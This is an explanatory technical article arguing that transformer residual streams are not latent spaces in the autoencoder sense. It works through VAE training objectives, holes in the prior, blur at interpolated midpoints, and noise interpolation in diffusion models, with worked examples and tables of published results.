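# Why transformer residual streams are not latent spaces in the autoencoder sense

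## What do "residual stream" and "latent space" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each position in the text, and its layers revise that vector one after another. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. An autoencoder is a different kind of network that compresses its input into a vector called a code, then rebuilds the input from the code alone. The space of possible codes is the autoencoder's latent space.

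Many people also use "latent space" to mean the space that a language model's internal vectors occupy. The term carries expectations that come mostly from image generators. A point halfway between two codes should give a picture between the two originals, a random code should give a plausible picture, and nearby codes should give similar pictures. Training makes some of this true for variational autoencoders and diffusion models, two common kinds of image generator. Language models have a different training objective, so these expectations need separate support there.

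### One prompt through a transformer

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example prompt "Thanks for all the". A model trained on enough English should predict "fish" as a likely next word. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In this example, the four words become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's starting vector.

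The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its embedding matrix holds more than 500 million numbers. The starting vector for "the" is the same in every sentence. Simple designs add a second learned vector for the token's position, while Llama 3 encodes position later, during attention.

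Then come the layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and forms a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. This is how the vector at "the" can come to carry the information that "Thanks" stands three places back. A mask blocks later positions, since predicting the next word would be trivial with the next word in view. The other part is a small feedforward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts produce a vector of the same length as the one they took in, and the model adds it to what was already there:

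h ← h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

That is the update rule in its shortest form, and it simplifies a little. Real blocks apply the two parts in turn, so the MLP works on a vector that already includes attention's contribution. Each part also receives a normalised copy of the stream, which layer normalisation makes by shifting and rescaling the vector to mean zero and standard deviation one and then applying a learned gain and offset. Written out, with a for the intermediate sum, one layer computes

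a = h + attention(norm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(norm(a))

The notation leaves out the earlier positions, which attention also uses. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. A four-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore has 128 hidden states, here of 4,096 numbers each.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to popularize the term "residual stream". They point out that, because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the Llama model, the final stream is a sum of 65 vectors: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Many people had called the stream's vectors "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues disliked the word because the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, and they proposed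 thinking of the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Layers add vectors to it, later layers use them, and whatever a layer adds stays until another layer cancels it by adding the negative. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly compare the stream to an addressable memory.

In the simplified account of Elhage and colleagues, which leaves out normalisation, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing what the model computes. The architecture therefore doesn't make any single coordinate special. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are directions or subspaces that emerged during training.

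At the top of the stack the model turns the last vector into a prediction. It normalises the final hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

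p(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and h_L the state after the last layer. The surrounding software picks a token, perhaps "fish", appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again.

The unembedding maps vectors back to the vocabulary, but it should not be expected to return the token that went in, even though its name suggests that it undoes the embedding. The name is understandable, since many models use one matrix for both steps, a practice called weight tying, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the unembedding as the reverse mapping. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a transformer that has no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Because this model is trained to predict the next token, the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token, so "Barack" leads to "Obama" and not back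 to "Barack". In a model with layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones.

Some current models don't follow the plain update rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream widened into several parallel vectors per position. A learned matrix mixes these vectors from layer to layer. To keep the signal stable, the matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one. The Kimi team's Attention Residuals depart further from the rule. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, whereas the ordinary stream counts every earlier output equally. The weights depend partly on a learned vector belonging to the receiving layer. Both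 designs change how layer outputs combine, but the model still starts from token embeddings and ends with scores for the next token.

### An encoder, a code and a decoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks with a code between them. The encoder maps an input x to a code z, and the decoder maps z to a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both networks together to make the reconstruction match the input, usually by reducing the squared error, as in the formulation that *Position* (2025) gives in a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders:

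z = encoder(x),  x̂ = decoder(z),  loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose x is a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and the code has only 30 numbers. The networks cannot copy every pixel value into the code, so they can reconstruct the image only by exploiting regularities across images of the same kind, so that 30 numbers are enough to identify each one. With a code of 4,096 numbers and no other restriction, the networks could simply learn to copy the image.

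An autoencoder for text that received "Thanks for all the" would have to return the same words, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next word, "fish".

The standard name for the kind of transformer described above, "decoder-only", adds to the confusion. Jurafsky and Martin trace the name to the original transformer, a translation system in which an encoder processed the source sentence and a decoder produced the translation. Later language models kept roughly the decoder half. So "decoder" in "decoder-only" refers to a network that generates text from left to right, which need not involve decoding a code.

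A plain autoencoder's decoder is trained only on the codes that the encoder produces for training images. The loss does not measure the decoder's output at points between those codes or at random points, so the output there may well be meaningless. Variational autoencoders address this by adding noise to the codes during training and penalising codes that stray from a chosen distribution. People who assume that any point in a "latent space" will decode to a recognisable picture usually have this kind of space in mind.

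### Four uses of "latent"

The oldest technical use of "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observed data. A topic model, for instance, treats the words of a news article as the product of a hidden mixture of subjects, which the statistician infers from the words. The latent variable is part of a hypothesis about how the data arose, and that hypothesis may be wrong.

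In an autoencoder, the latent is the code. The encoder computes it, so it is unobserved only in the loose sense that it appears in neither the input nor the output. In a variational autoencoder, the code is also the unobserved variable of a probabilistic model, so both senses of "latent" apply. The common encyclopedia definition of a latent space is close to the autoencoder usage. It describes an embedding of a set of items in which "similar items are positioned closer to one another", usually with fewer dimensions than the data. Applying this definition to hidden states assumes that nearby states mean similar things, which has to be checked by measurement.

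A third, broad use of "latent space" covers any learned vector inside a neural network. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, defines it as "the continuous, learned representational space" in which a model handles information that it does not put into words, and more precisely as "the family of hidden-state spaces". By this definition, every transformer has a latent space, and so does every other network with a hidden layer.

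They have a good reason to use one name for hidden states of every kind. They study methods that keep intermediate work in vectors when an ordinary model would write it out as text. In continuous thought, for example, a model's last hidden state becomes its next input, and in other methods agents exchange vectors instead of messages. The important distinction for these methods is between vectors and tokens. Tokens come from a finite list, people can read them, and turning a hidden state into a token discards information. Hidden states of every kind differ from tokens in these ways.

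Yu and colleagues devote a section to how a language model's hidden states differ from the codes of an image generator. They write that a reconstruction objective shapes the visual spaces and produces a fairly smooth region where straight-line interpolation gives coherent intermediate pictures. Next-token prediction organises a language model's hidden states, with "no explicit constraint on the geometry of the space". They also describe a token sequence as a trajectory through latent space, whereas an autoencoder would represent it as a point.

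For readers who pick up the phrase without reading that section, "continuous" is the word most likely to mislead. Hidden states are continuous in that their coordinates are real numbers and gradients can pass through them, which is all that many of the surveyed methods need. This doesn't mean that every point in the space represents something. The survey is itself a little imprecise about this when it lists the merits of latent space and calls it a "structured, differentiable manifold". The architecture provides the differentiability, but how much structure the space has, and of what kind, has to be tested empirically.

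The fourth use comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers usually train on the hidden states of a finished language model. It encodes each hidden state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of the directions whose numbers are nonzero. In this research, a "latent" is one entry in that list together with its direction. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines it as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" only for a concept that the language model operates on, and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one. However, *Position* treats "feature", "neuron" and "dimension" as interchangeable.

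A sparse autoencoder does have an encoder, a code and a reconstruction loss. However, it takes in a hidden state and outputs an approximation of that state, not text. Researchers who find useful latents this way learn something about directions in the residual stream, but the stream is still not a code that a decoder has learned to turn back into a sentence.

### What the strict sense requires

In the strict sense, a latent space is a space of codes that each represent a whole input, with a known or learned distribution over the codes and a decoder trained to turn them back into data. Four properties make this kind of space useful. A plain autoencoder with a narrow code has two of them, the bottleneck and the single code per input. A variational autoencoder is designed to have all four.

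1. A prior. This is the distribution from which codes come, whether by assumption or by training, and it lets one draw new codes. Without a prior, "take a random point" is an incomplete instruction, because somebody still has to decide how to draw 4,096 numbers.

2. A bottleneck, meaning a limit on how much information about the input a code may carry. The limit can come from the size of the code, from added noise or from a penalty in the loss. Elhage and colleagues use the phrase "bottleneck activations" for something else, namely that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the neurons that communicate through it. Their point concerns traffic between layers.

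3. One code per input. A single vector stands for the whole picture or sentence, and the decoder needs nothing besides. Only then does moving from one input to another amount to moving between two points.

4. A decoder trained on the neighbourhood of each code. During training the decoder has to produce sensible output from points close to a code as well as from the code itself, and this is what entitles anyone to expect that a small step in the space will make a small change in the result.

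## What makes the codes of a variational autoencoder safe to interpolate and sample?

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each input a probability distribution over codes instead of a single point. Training draws one code from that distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from it. A penalty keeps the distributions wide and near the centre of the space, where people will later draw new codes. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) independently introduced the method at about the same time.

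### The training objective

The method begins with a hypothesis about how the data arose. A code z comes from the prior p(z), usually N(0, I), which is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. The decoder then turns z into a probability distribution over inputs, written p(x|z). Training should make the real images probable under this hypothesis, which means raising

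ln p(x) = ln ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

for every training image x. The integral covers all possible codes, and nobody can compute it exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

The encoder makes the problem manageable by proposing codes that could plausibly have produced x. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate, and these define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x), which is the cloud. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns it into an average over codes from the cloud:

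ln p(x) = ln E_q[ p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ ln p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which training maximises. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap between the two sides measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true distribution of codes that could have produced x.

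The first term of the bound is higher when the decoder reconstructs the input better. If the decoder outputs a picture x̂(z) and the model assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance around it, this term is the squared error of an ordinary autoencoder with a minus sign and a scale factor. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution q differs from p. It is the average of ln q − ln p over codes drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Natural logarithms give the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

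For a code with one coordinate, the average of ln q is −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½, and the average of ln p is −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With more than one coordinate, the KL term is the sum of the penalties for each coordinate. The μ² part penalises codes far from the origin. The rest is zero at σ = 1 and rises as σ moves away from 1 in either direction. As σ approaches zero, −ln σ² grows without limit, and each halving of an already small σ adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit, to the KL term. The KL term therefore acts as a bottleneck, because it penalises greater precision in a code.

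The random draw is z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from N(0, 1). All the randomness comes from ε, so the reconstruction error has a derivative with respect to μ and σ, and training can adjust the encoder despite the random step. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

Neither term would work alone. The reconstruction term pushes σ towards zero, because the decoder can reconstruct an input more accurately from an exact code than from a noisy one. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) notes that without the KL term, the best encoder shrinks each cloud to a single point. The model is then a classical autoencoder, according to the review *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017). If only the KL term were used, every cloud would become identical to the prior, and the codes would carry no information about the inputs.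 Something close to this failure, called posterior collapse, can happen in practice when the decoder can model the data without using the code.

### An example with two data points

Suppose the dataset consists of two numbers, +1 and −1, and the code has one coordinate. The encoder centres the two clouds at +1 and −1 and gives both the same width σ.

A code z could have come from either cloud, so the decoder has to hedge. Under squared error, its best output is the average of the two data points, weighted by how likely each was to produce z. The weight of +1 is proportional to exp(−(z − 1)²/2σ²), and the weight of −1 to exp(−(z + 1)²/2σ²). Dividing the difference of the weights by their sum gives

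x̂(z) = tanh(z/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The formula is well known in communications engineering, where the task is to estimate a signal of +1 or −1 from a noisy measurement. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give it in that form.

At the midpoint, z = 0, the slope of this curve is 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the slope from 4 to 100 and the KL per data point from 0.82 to 2.31 nats. The table adds two other noise levels. Its fourth column gives the part of the path from −1 to +1 where the output is in transition, between −0.9 and 0.9.

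| Noise σ | KL per point (nats) | Slope at midpoint | Part of path in transition | Draws that land past the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | all of it | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 4 | 37% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 11 | 13% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 100 | 1.5% | practically none |

At σ = 1 the transition is very gentle, but reconstruction is poor: even the code at +1 decodes to only 0.76. At σ = 0.1 reconstruction is almost perfect, but the best decoder returns −1 along nearly half the path, jumps, and returns +1 along the rest. So a VAE can have flat regions and a sharp jump too, if its noise is small compared with the distance between codes. Noise makes the transition gentle, and the KL term is why training doesn't remove that noise even though it makes reconstruction worse.

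The penalty on μ also matters. Without it, the encoder could keep σ = 1 and move the two means out to +10 and −10. The decoder's curve would then have the same shape as for σ = 0.1, but stretched tenfold. The KL term for this arrangement is 50 nats per point.

### What a plain autoencoder leaves open

In a plain autoencoder trained on the same two points, the decoder is trained only on the codes +1 and −1. Any decoder that returns the right number at those two codes has zero loss. This includes both the straight line x̂ = z and a curve that reaches 40 at the midpoint. Which decoder training produces depends on the network's architecture and on how the training run goes.

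The straight line is smoother than any of the tanh curves in the table except the one for σ = 1, so it would be wrong to think that adding a little noise always makes a decoder smoother along the whole path. Near a code, the decoder is roughly a straight line with slope x̂′, so for small σ the expected squared error is about

(x − x̂(μ))² + σ² x̂′(μ)²

The second part is a penalty on the decoder's slope at the code. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) derives the general version for decoders with many inputs and outputs, and *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) describes it as a squared penalty on the decoder's slopes, weighted by the noise variance. In the two-point example, the penalty flattens the curve around +1 and −1. The output still has to change from one value to the other, so the change occurs in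 the gap between the clouds and spreads out only when the clouds are wide enough to overlap.

Noise therefore makes small steps around a code safe at any σ, but a gradual path between two codes depends on how much their noise distributions overlap. For very small σ, no training run would find the ideal decoder that the formula describes. At σ = 0.1, the midpoint lies ten standard deviations from both means, so training would never sample it. A real network would fill the gap with whatever curve it tends towards, much as in a plain autoencoder. At σ = 0.3, about one draw in 2,300 lands past the midpoint, so a long training run does provide evidence for the jump.

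A VAE can also sample perfectly but interpolate badly. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) proves that when the encoder and decoder can represent any function, the best VAE divides the code space into cells, one per training point, all with equal probability under the prior. If the data points were +1 and −1, for example, every positive code would decode to +1 and every negative code to −1, and the KL term would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every draw from the prior would decode to a real data point, but interpolating between the two points would produce one of them and then jump abruptly to the other. Part of the reason real VAEs don't reach this solution is that the usual Gaussian encoder cannot represent half a bell curve, which is the distribution of codes each point would need.

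*Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) reports a milder form of this separation in trained networks. The researchers used 32-by-32-pixel images of a line running from the centre, with only its angle varying, so a correct interpolation turns the line steadily from one angle to the other by the shortest route. They scored how closely the intermediate images resembled real ones and how steadily the angle changed. The plain autoencoder's intermediate images were typically unrealistic. The VAE's looked like proper lines, but their angles did not follow a smooth or short path, and it scored very poorly on smoothness. Another kind of noise, randomly deleting parts of the code during training, consistently gave abrupt jumps. The researchers note that no standard autoencoder objective explicitly rewards good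 interpolation. They got much better results by training a second network to detect interpolated images and training the autoencoder to produce ones that it could not detect.

### Holes in the prior

The KL term compares each input's cloud with the prior separately, but drawing new codes from N(0, I) requires the clouds of all the inputs together to cover the prior. The average of all the clouds is called the aggregate posterior. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a hole as a region with high density under the prior and low density under the aggregate posterior. Rezende and Viola show that the ELBO leaves the decoder completely unconstrained where the clouds have practically no density, so a code from a hole can decode to anything.

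The two-point example has a large hole when the noise is small. At σ = 0.1, about 71% of draws from N(0, 1) land more than 3σ from both code means. The origin, where the prior is densest, lies in the middle of the hole. At σ = 0.5, about 1% of draws land that far from both means.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, found an exact way to separate the two things that the KL term measures:

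average KL = mutual information between input and code + KL(aggregate posterior ‖ prior)

The mutual information is how much can be learned from a code about which training example it came from, and it must be high for the code to be useful. The other part, the mismatch that produces holes, could in principle be zero without any loss of information. With two data points and σ = 0.1, the source of a code can be identified almost perfectly, so the mutual information is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The remaining 1.6 of the 2.31 nats are mismatch.

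Hoffman and Johnson then measured both parts for VAEs trained on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With a two-dimensional code, the mutual information was 7.20 nats and the mismatch was only 0.21. With ten dimensions they were 10.82 and 8.35, and with twenty, 10.67 and 9.53. Identifying one image among 60,000 perfectly would take 11.00 nats. Roughly speaking, a two-dimensional code leaves about 45 training images as possible sources, so the clouds of different images overlap a great deal. A ten-dimensional code leaves little more than one, so the clouds hardly overlap at all.

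Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with two-dimensional codes on digits and on photographs of a face, decoded a regular grid of codes, and printed the resulting images side by side as a map. Pictures like these did much to form the popular idea of a latent space as a continuous sheet of plausible images. In Hoffman and Johnson's measurements, two dimensions is the favourable case, with almost no mismatch between codes and prior, but most practical models need many more dimensions.

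*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) states that the per-input penalty places no explicit constraint on the aggregate posterior. That is true of the loss as written, but Hoffman and Johnson's identity implies that the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior can't exceed the average KL. In their ten-dimensional model, that limit was 19.17 nats, which is far too loose to rule out holes.

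*Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) uses holes to detect outliers. In one demonstration, a VAE learned only the digits 0 and 1, with codes on the surface of a sphere. When it encoded images of the digit 9, their codes gathered in the hole left by the codes for 0 and 1. The paper also defines a hole in a second way, as a place where two neighbouring codes decode to very different outputs. The sharp jump in the two-point example is a hole in this second sense. In the cell-shaped solution of Rezende and Viola, the jump remains even though the codes match the prior exactly.

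A heavier KL term makes holes smaller. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports that at very high weights the aggregate posterior approximately matches the prior. But reconstruction gets worse, and *CoVAE* (2025) notes that it is hard to find a weight that both recovers the prior and gives good samples. *CoVAE* also identifies holes as the main reason VAE samples are relatively poor. It describes the widespread remedy as training the VAE with a small KL weight for good reconstruction, then training a separate generative model on the codes. New codes are then drawn from that model instead of N(0, I).

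### Blurry midpoints

Where clouds do overlap, the decoder's best output is an average. In the two-point example, the midpoint decodes to 0, which is not in the dataset but is a reasonable intermediate value. But a pixel-by-pixel average of photographs of two different faces shows both faces superimposed, not a plausible face between them.

Rezende and Viola prove more generally that, under squared error, the best decoder's output at any code is a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on the images whose clouds are densest there. Good interpolation between two faces therefore needs other, similar faces whose codes lie between them, because an average of similar pictures is still recognisable as a picture. If the region between two codes contains only the outer edges of unrelated clouds, the average will be a blur.

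Blurry VAE images result from both the squared-error loss, which people often blame, and the encoder, which determines which images are averaged together. Rezende and Viola attribute the blur mainly to encoders that cannot separate the training images well enough, rather than to the loss. The two-point example partly supports them, because reducing σ removes the average at almost every code while the loss stays the same. However, *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) shows that the best squared-error output is an average whenever several inputs share a code, whatever the reason they share it. A code too small to record every blade of grass therefore leads to averaging even without noise.

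### Smoothness without noise

If the noise helps because it restrains the decoder, other restraints might work equally well. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*. They observed that a Gaussian VAE is, in practice, a deterministic autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input. They removed the noise and added two explicit penalties to the reconstruction error. One, proportional to ‖z‖², keeps the codes from spreading without limit. The other restrains the decoder, and they tried three versions: a penalty on the decoder's weights, a penalty on its slope at the codes, and spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how far it can stretch its input.

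Removing the KL term also removes the prior, so Ghosh and colleagues fitted either a single Gaussian or a mixture of ten Gaussians to the codes after training and drew new codes from it. They judged the resulting images by Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's features for generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The table gives their results for MNIST and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. For the VAE, the single Gaussian is its own prior.

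| Model and dataset | Midpoints between two images | Samples, one Gaussian | Samples, ten Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | 18.2 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Plain autoencoder, MNIST | 17.1 | 58.7 | 10.7 |
| Autoencoder with spectral normalisation, MNIST | 15.2 | 19.7 | 11.7 |
| VAE, CelebA | 44.5 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain autoencoder, CelebA | 50.9 | 127.9 | 45.1 |
| Autoencoder with spectral normalisation, CelebA | 39.5 | 44.7 | 41.0 |

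The regularised autoencoder gave better midpoints than the VAE on both datasets, so sampling noise is only one of several ways to get a well-behaved decoder. Even the plain autoencoder's midpoints were slightly better than the VAE's on MNIST, though somewhat worse on CelebA. Its samples were very poor when codes were drawn from a single Gaussian, but about as good as the VAE's, or better, when they were drawn from a mixture of ten. The decoder had evidently learned to handle the region that real codes occupy, but a single Gaussian described that region poorly.

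This seems to conflict with the experiment on lines, where the plain autoencoder's intermediate images were unrealistic. The two studies used different data, networks and measures, and the Fréchet distance does not test whether a path changes steadily. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that neural networks are surprisingly smooth even without explicit regularisation. This smoothness can give a plain autoencoder good midpoints, but its loss does not ensure them, and it did not produce them for the lines.

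Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on molecules written as structured strings, where one wrong symbol can make the whole output invalid. They searched the code space for molecules that scored high on a chemical property and counted how many of the decoded strings were valid. A standard VAE for such strings produced 28% valid molecules, their deterministic version produced 72%, and a VAE with the same fixed amount of noise for every input produced 76%. In this test, noise worked as well as the deterministic method when its amount was fixed rather than set by the encoder.

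### What remains of the KL term in current image models

The "latent space" of an image generator now usually belongs to an autoencoder with only weak KL regularisation. In *Generative modelling in latent space*, Dieleman (2025) reports that developers almost always scale the KL term down, usually by several orders of magnitude, because at full strength it limits the codes too severely and ruins reconstruction. He argues that the scaled-down term is far too weak to make the codes Gaussian, and that it mostly suppresses outliers and keeps the codes at a reasonable scale. He considers the word "variational" largely historical and would prefer "KL-regularised autoencoders".

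Early VAEs usually compressed an image into a single vector, whereas a typical modern encoder turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid of vectors with eight numbers each, only 24 times fewer numbers than the original. Dieleman calls such codes "advanced pixels" because one can often recognise the animal in a photograph from a plot of its codes. Developers add further losses that reward realistic texture, which removes much of the blur. A second model, now usually a diffusion model, learns how the codes of real images are distributed and produces new ones for the decoder, since developers do not expect a draw from N(0, I) to decode to a picture.

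## What counts as a latent in a diffusion model?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network called the denoiser estimates which part of its input is noise. Researchers use "latent" for the starting noise, for the compressed image codes that many of these models operate on, and for the denoiser's internal activations. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) adds the encoded text prompt to the candidates and finds it unclear which of them should count as the model's latent space.

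### The starting noise

Training takes an image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε of the same size:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 0 to T, where T is often 1,000, and α_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The denoiser receives x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of its estimate of ε. By step T almost nothing of the image remains, so the distribution of x_T is very close to N(0, I) for any starting image. Generation can therefore begin with a new sample from N(0, I).

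In a VAE, the encoder has to learn to cover the prior, and it can leave holes. In a diffusion model, the mixing formula replaces the encoder and covers the prior by construction, though the match can be slightly off in practice. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, point out that a common implementation of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, stops at α_T = 0.0047. The square root of that is about 0.07, so about 7% of the image's amplitude remains at the last step. Version 3.5 corrects this.

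The original sampling method adds a little fresh noise after every denoising step, so one starting point can lead to very different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, left the fresh noise out. Their method, DDIM, works with any denoiser trained in the usual way. From the denoiser's estimate ε̂, each step computes a guess at the finished image and then mixes some of the estimated noise back in:

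x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

The finished image is now a function of x_T and, if the model takes one, the prompt. Song and colleagues found that images made from the same x_T in 20 steps and in 1,000 steps often differed only in minor details.

With small enough steps, the procedure follows a differential equation that can also be solved in reverse, from image to noise. This is called inversion. Song and colleagues inverted small photographs, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and then regenerated them. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000.

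*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) says that deterministic sampling gives rise to "an implicit latent space", while *There and Back Again* (2024) lists the lack of one as a drawback of diffusion models. The two papers define the term differently. In deterministic sampling, the starting noise determines the image, but *There and Back Again* requires a representation that is low-dimensional, interpretable or editable. The noise for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, as many as the image itself, so there is no bottleneck.

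### The compressed code

Running a denoiser many times over millions of pixel values takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation by running the denoiser on the codes of a frozen, separately trained autoencoder. Each denoising step then works on a small code, and the decoder runs only once per image.

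Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The grid has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image. Version 3.5 has 16 numbers per cell, which reduces the compression to a factor of 12. In both versions, the starting noise is the same size as the grid, so all the compression happens in the autoencoder.

In one of their two variants, Rombach and colleagues added the KL term with a weight of only about one millionth, to stop the codes from spreading arbitrarily far. A term that weak has little effect on their scale. Early versions of Stable Diffusion multiply every code by 0.18215 to bring the standard deviation to about one, so the raw codes have a standard deviation of about 5.5, compared with 1 for a standard VAE's prior.

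Some developers have since dropped the KL term. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) fine-tunes its autoencoders without it. Restoring it at a weight of one millionth improved all but one of the scores for the version trained purely on reconstruction, though the researchers ran each setting only once. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) takes its codes from an image-recognition network that was not designed for generation. As *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) explains, this method freezes the existing encoder and trains only a decoder for it. The codes have far more dimensions than usual, which many practitioners had expected to cause trouble for diffusion, but training was stable and efficient. Other researchers are returning to models that generate pixels directly, with no autoencoder and no compressed code. *Coevolving Representations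 in Joint Image-Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a recent surge of interest in these models, which avoid an autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Averaging the compressed codes of two images gives something close to a pixel-by-pixel blend, not an intermediate image. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) found this with Stable Diffusion in *Smooth Diffusion*, and the results lost much of the detail. This fits the description of such codes as "advanced pixels", since each cell of the grid mostly describes its own patch of the image. To get an intermediate image, people usually interpolate the starting noise.

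### Why a straight line through noise fails

Two independent draws z₁ and z₂ from N(0, I) in D dimensions each have a length close to √D, because the squared length is a sum of D squares that average one. For D = 16,384 this is 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Each coordinate of the midpoint (z₁ + z₂)/2 has variance ½, so the midpoint's length is close to √(D/2), or 90.5. That is more than 50 standard deviations too short, and the denoiser almost never receives such a vector at the highest noise level during training. Landolsi and Kahl describe images generated from such midpoints as washed out and severely lacking in detail.

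In two dimensions, the same calculation gives a shortfall of about 0.4, which is well within the normal variation in length, so straight lines are much less of a problem in the two-dimensional codes that made VAE maps famous.

The usual remedy is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which moves along an arc. If θ is the angle between the two vectors and w runs from 0 to 1,

z(w) = [sin((1 − w)θ) · z₁ + sin(wθ) · z₂] / sin θ

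Two random vectors in 16,384 dimensions are typically within half a degree of perpendicular. At the midpoint, spherical linear interpolation (slerp) therefore gives each vector a weight of 0.707 instead of the 0.5 used in linear interpolation, which restores the length to 128. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that slerp preserves the noise distribution in the limit of many dimensions, whereas linear interpolation shifts it.

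Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They inverted photographs from 50 categories, interpolated between 1,250 pairs from the same category, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the category. They also computed the Fréchet distance to real images (lower is better). Their own method divides any weighted sum of noise vectors by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which restores the right variance for any number of inputs.

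| Method | Category recognised | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.92% | 199 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Rescaled sum | 67.4% | 38.9 |

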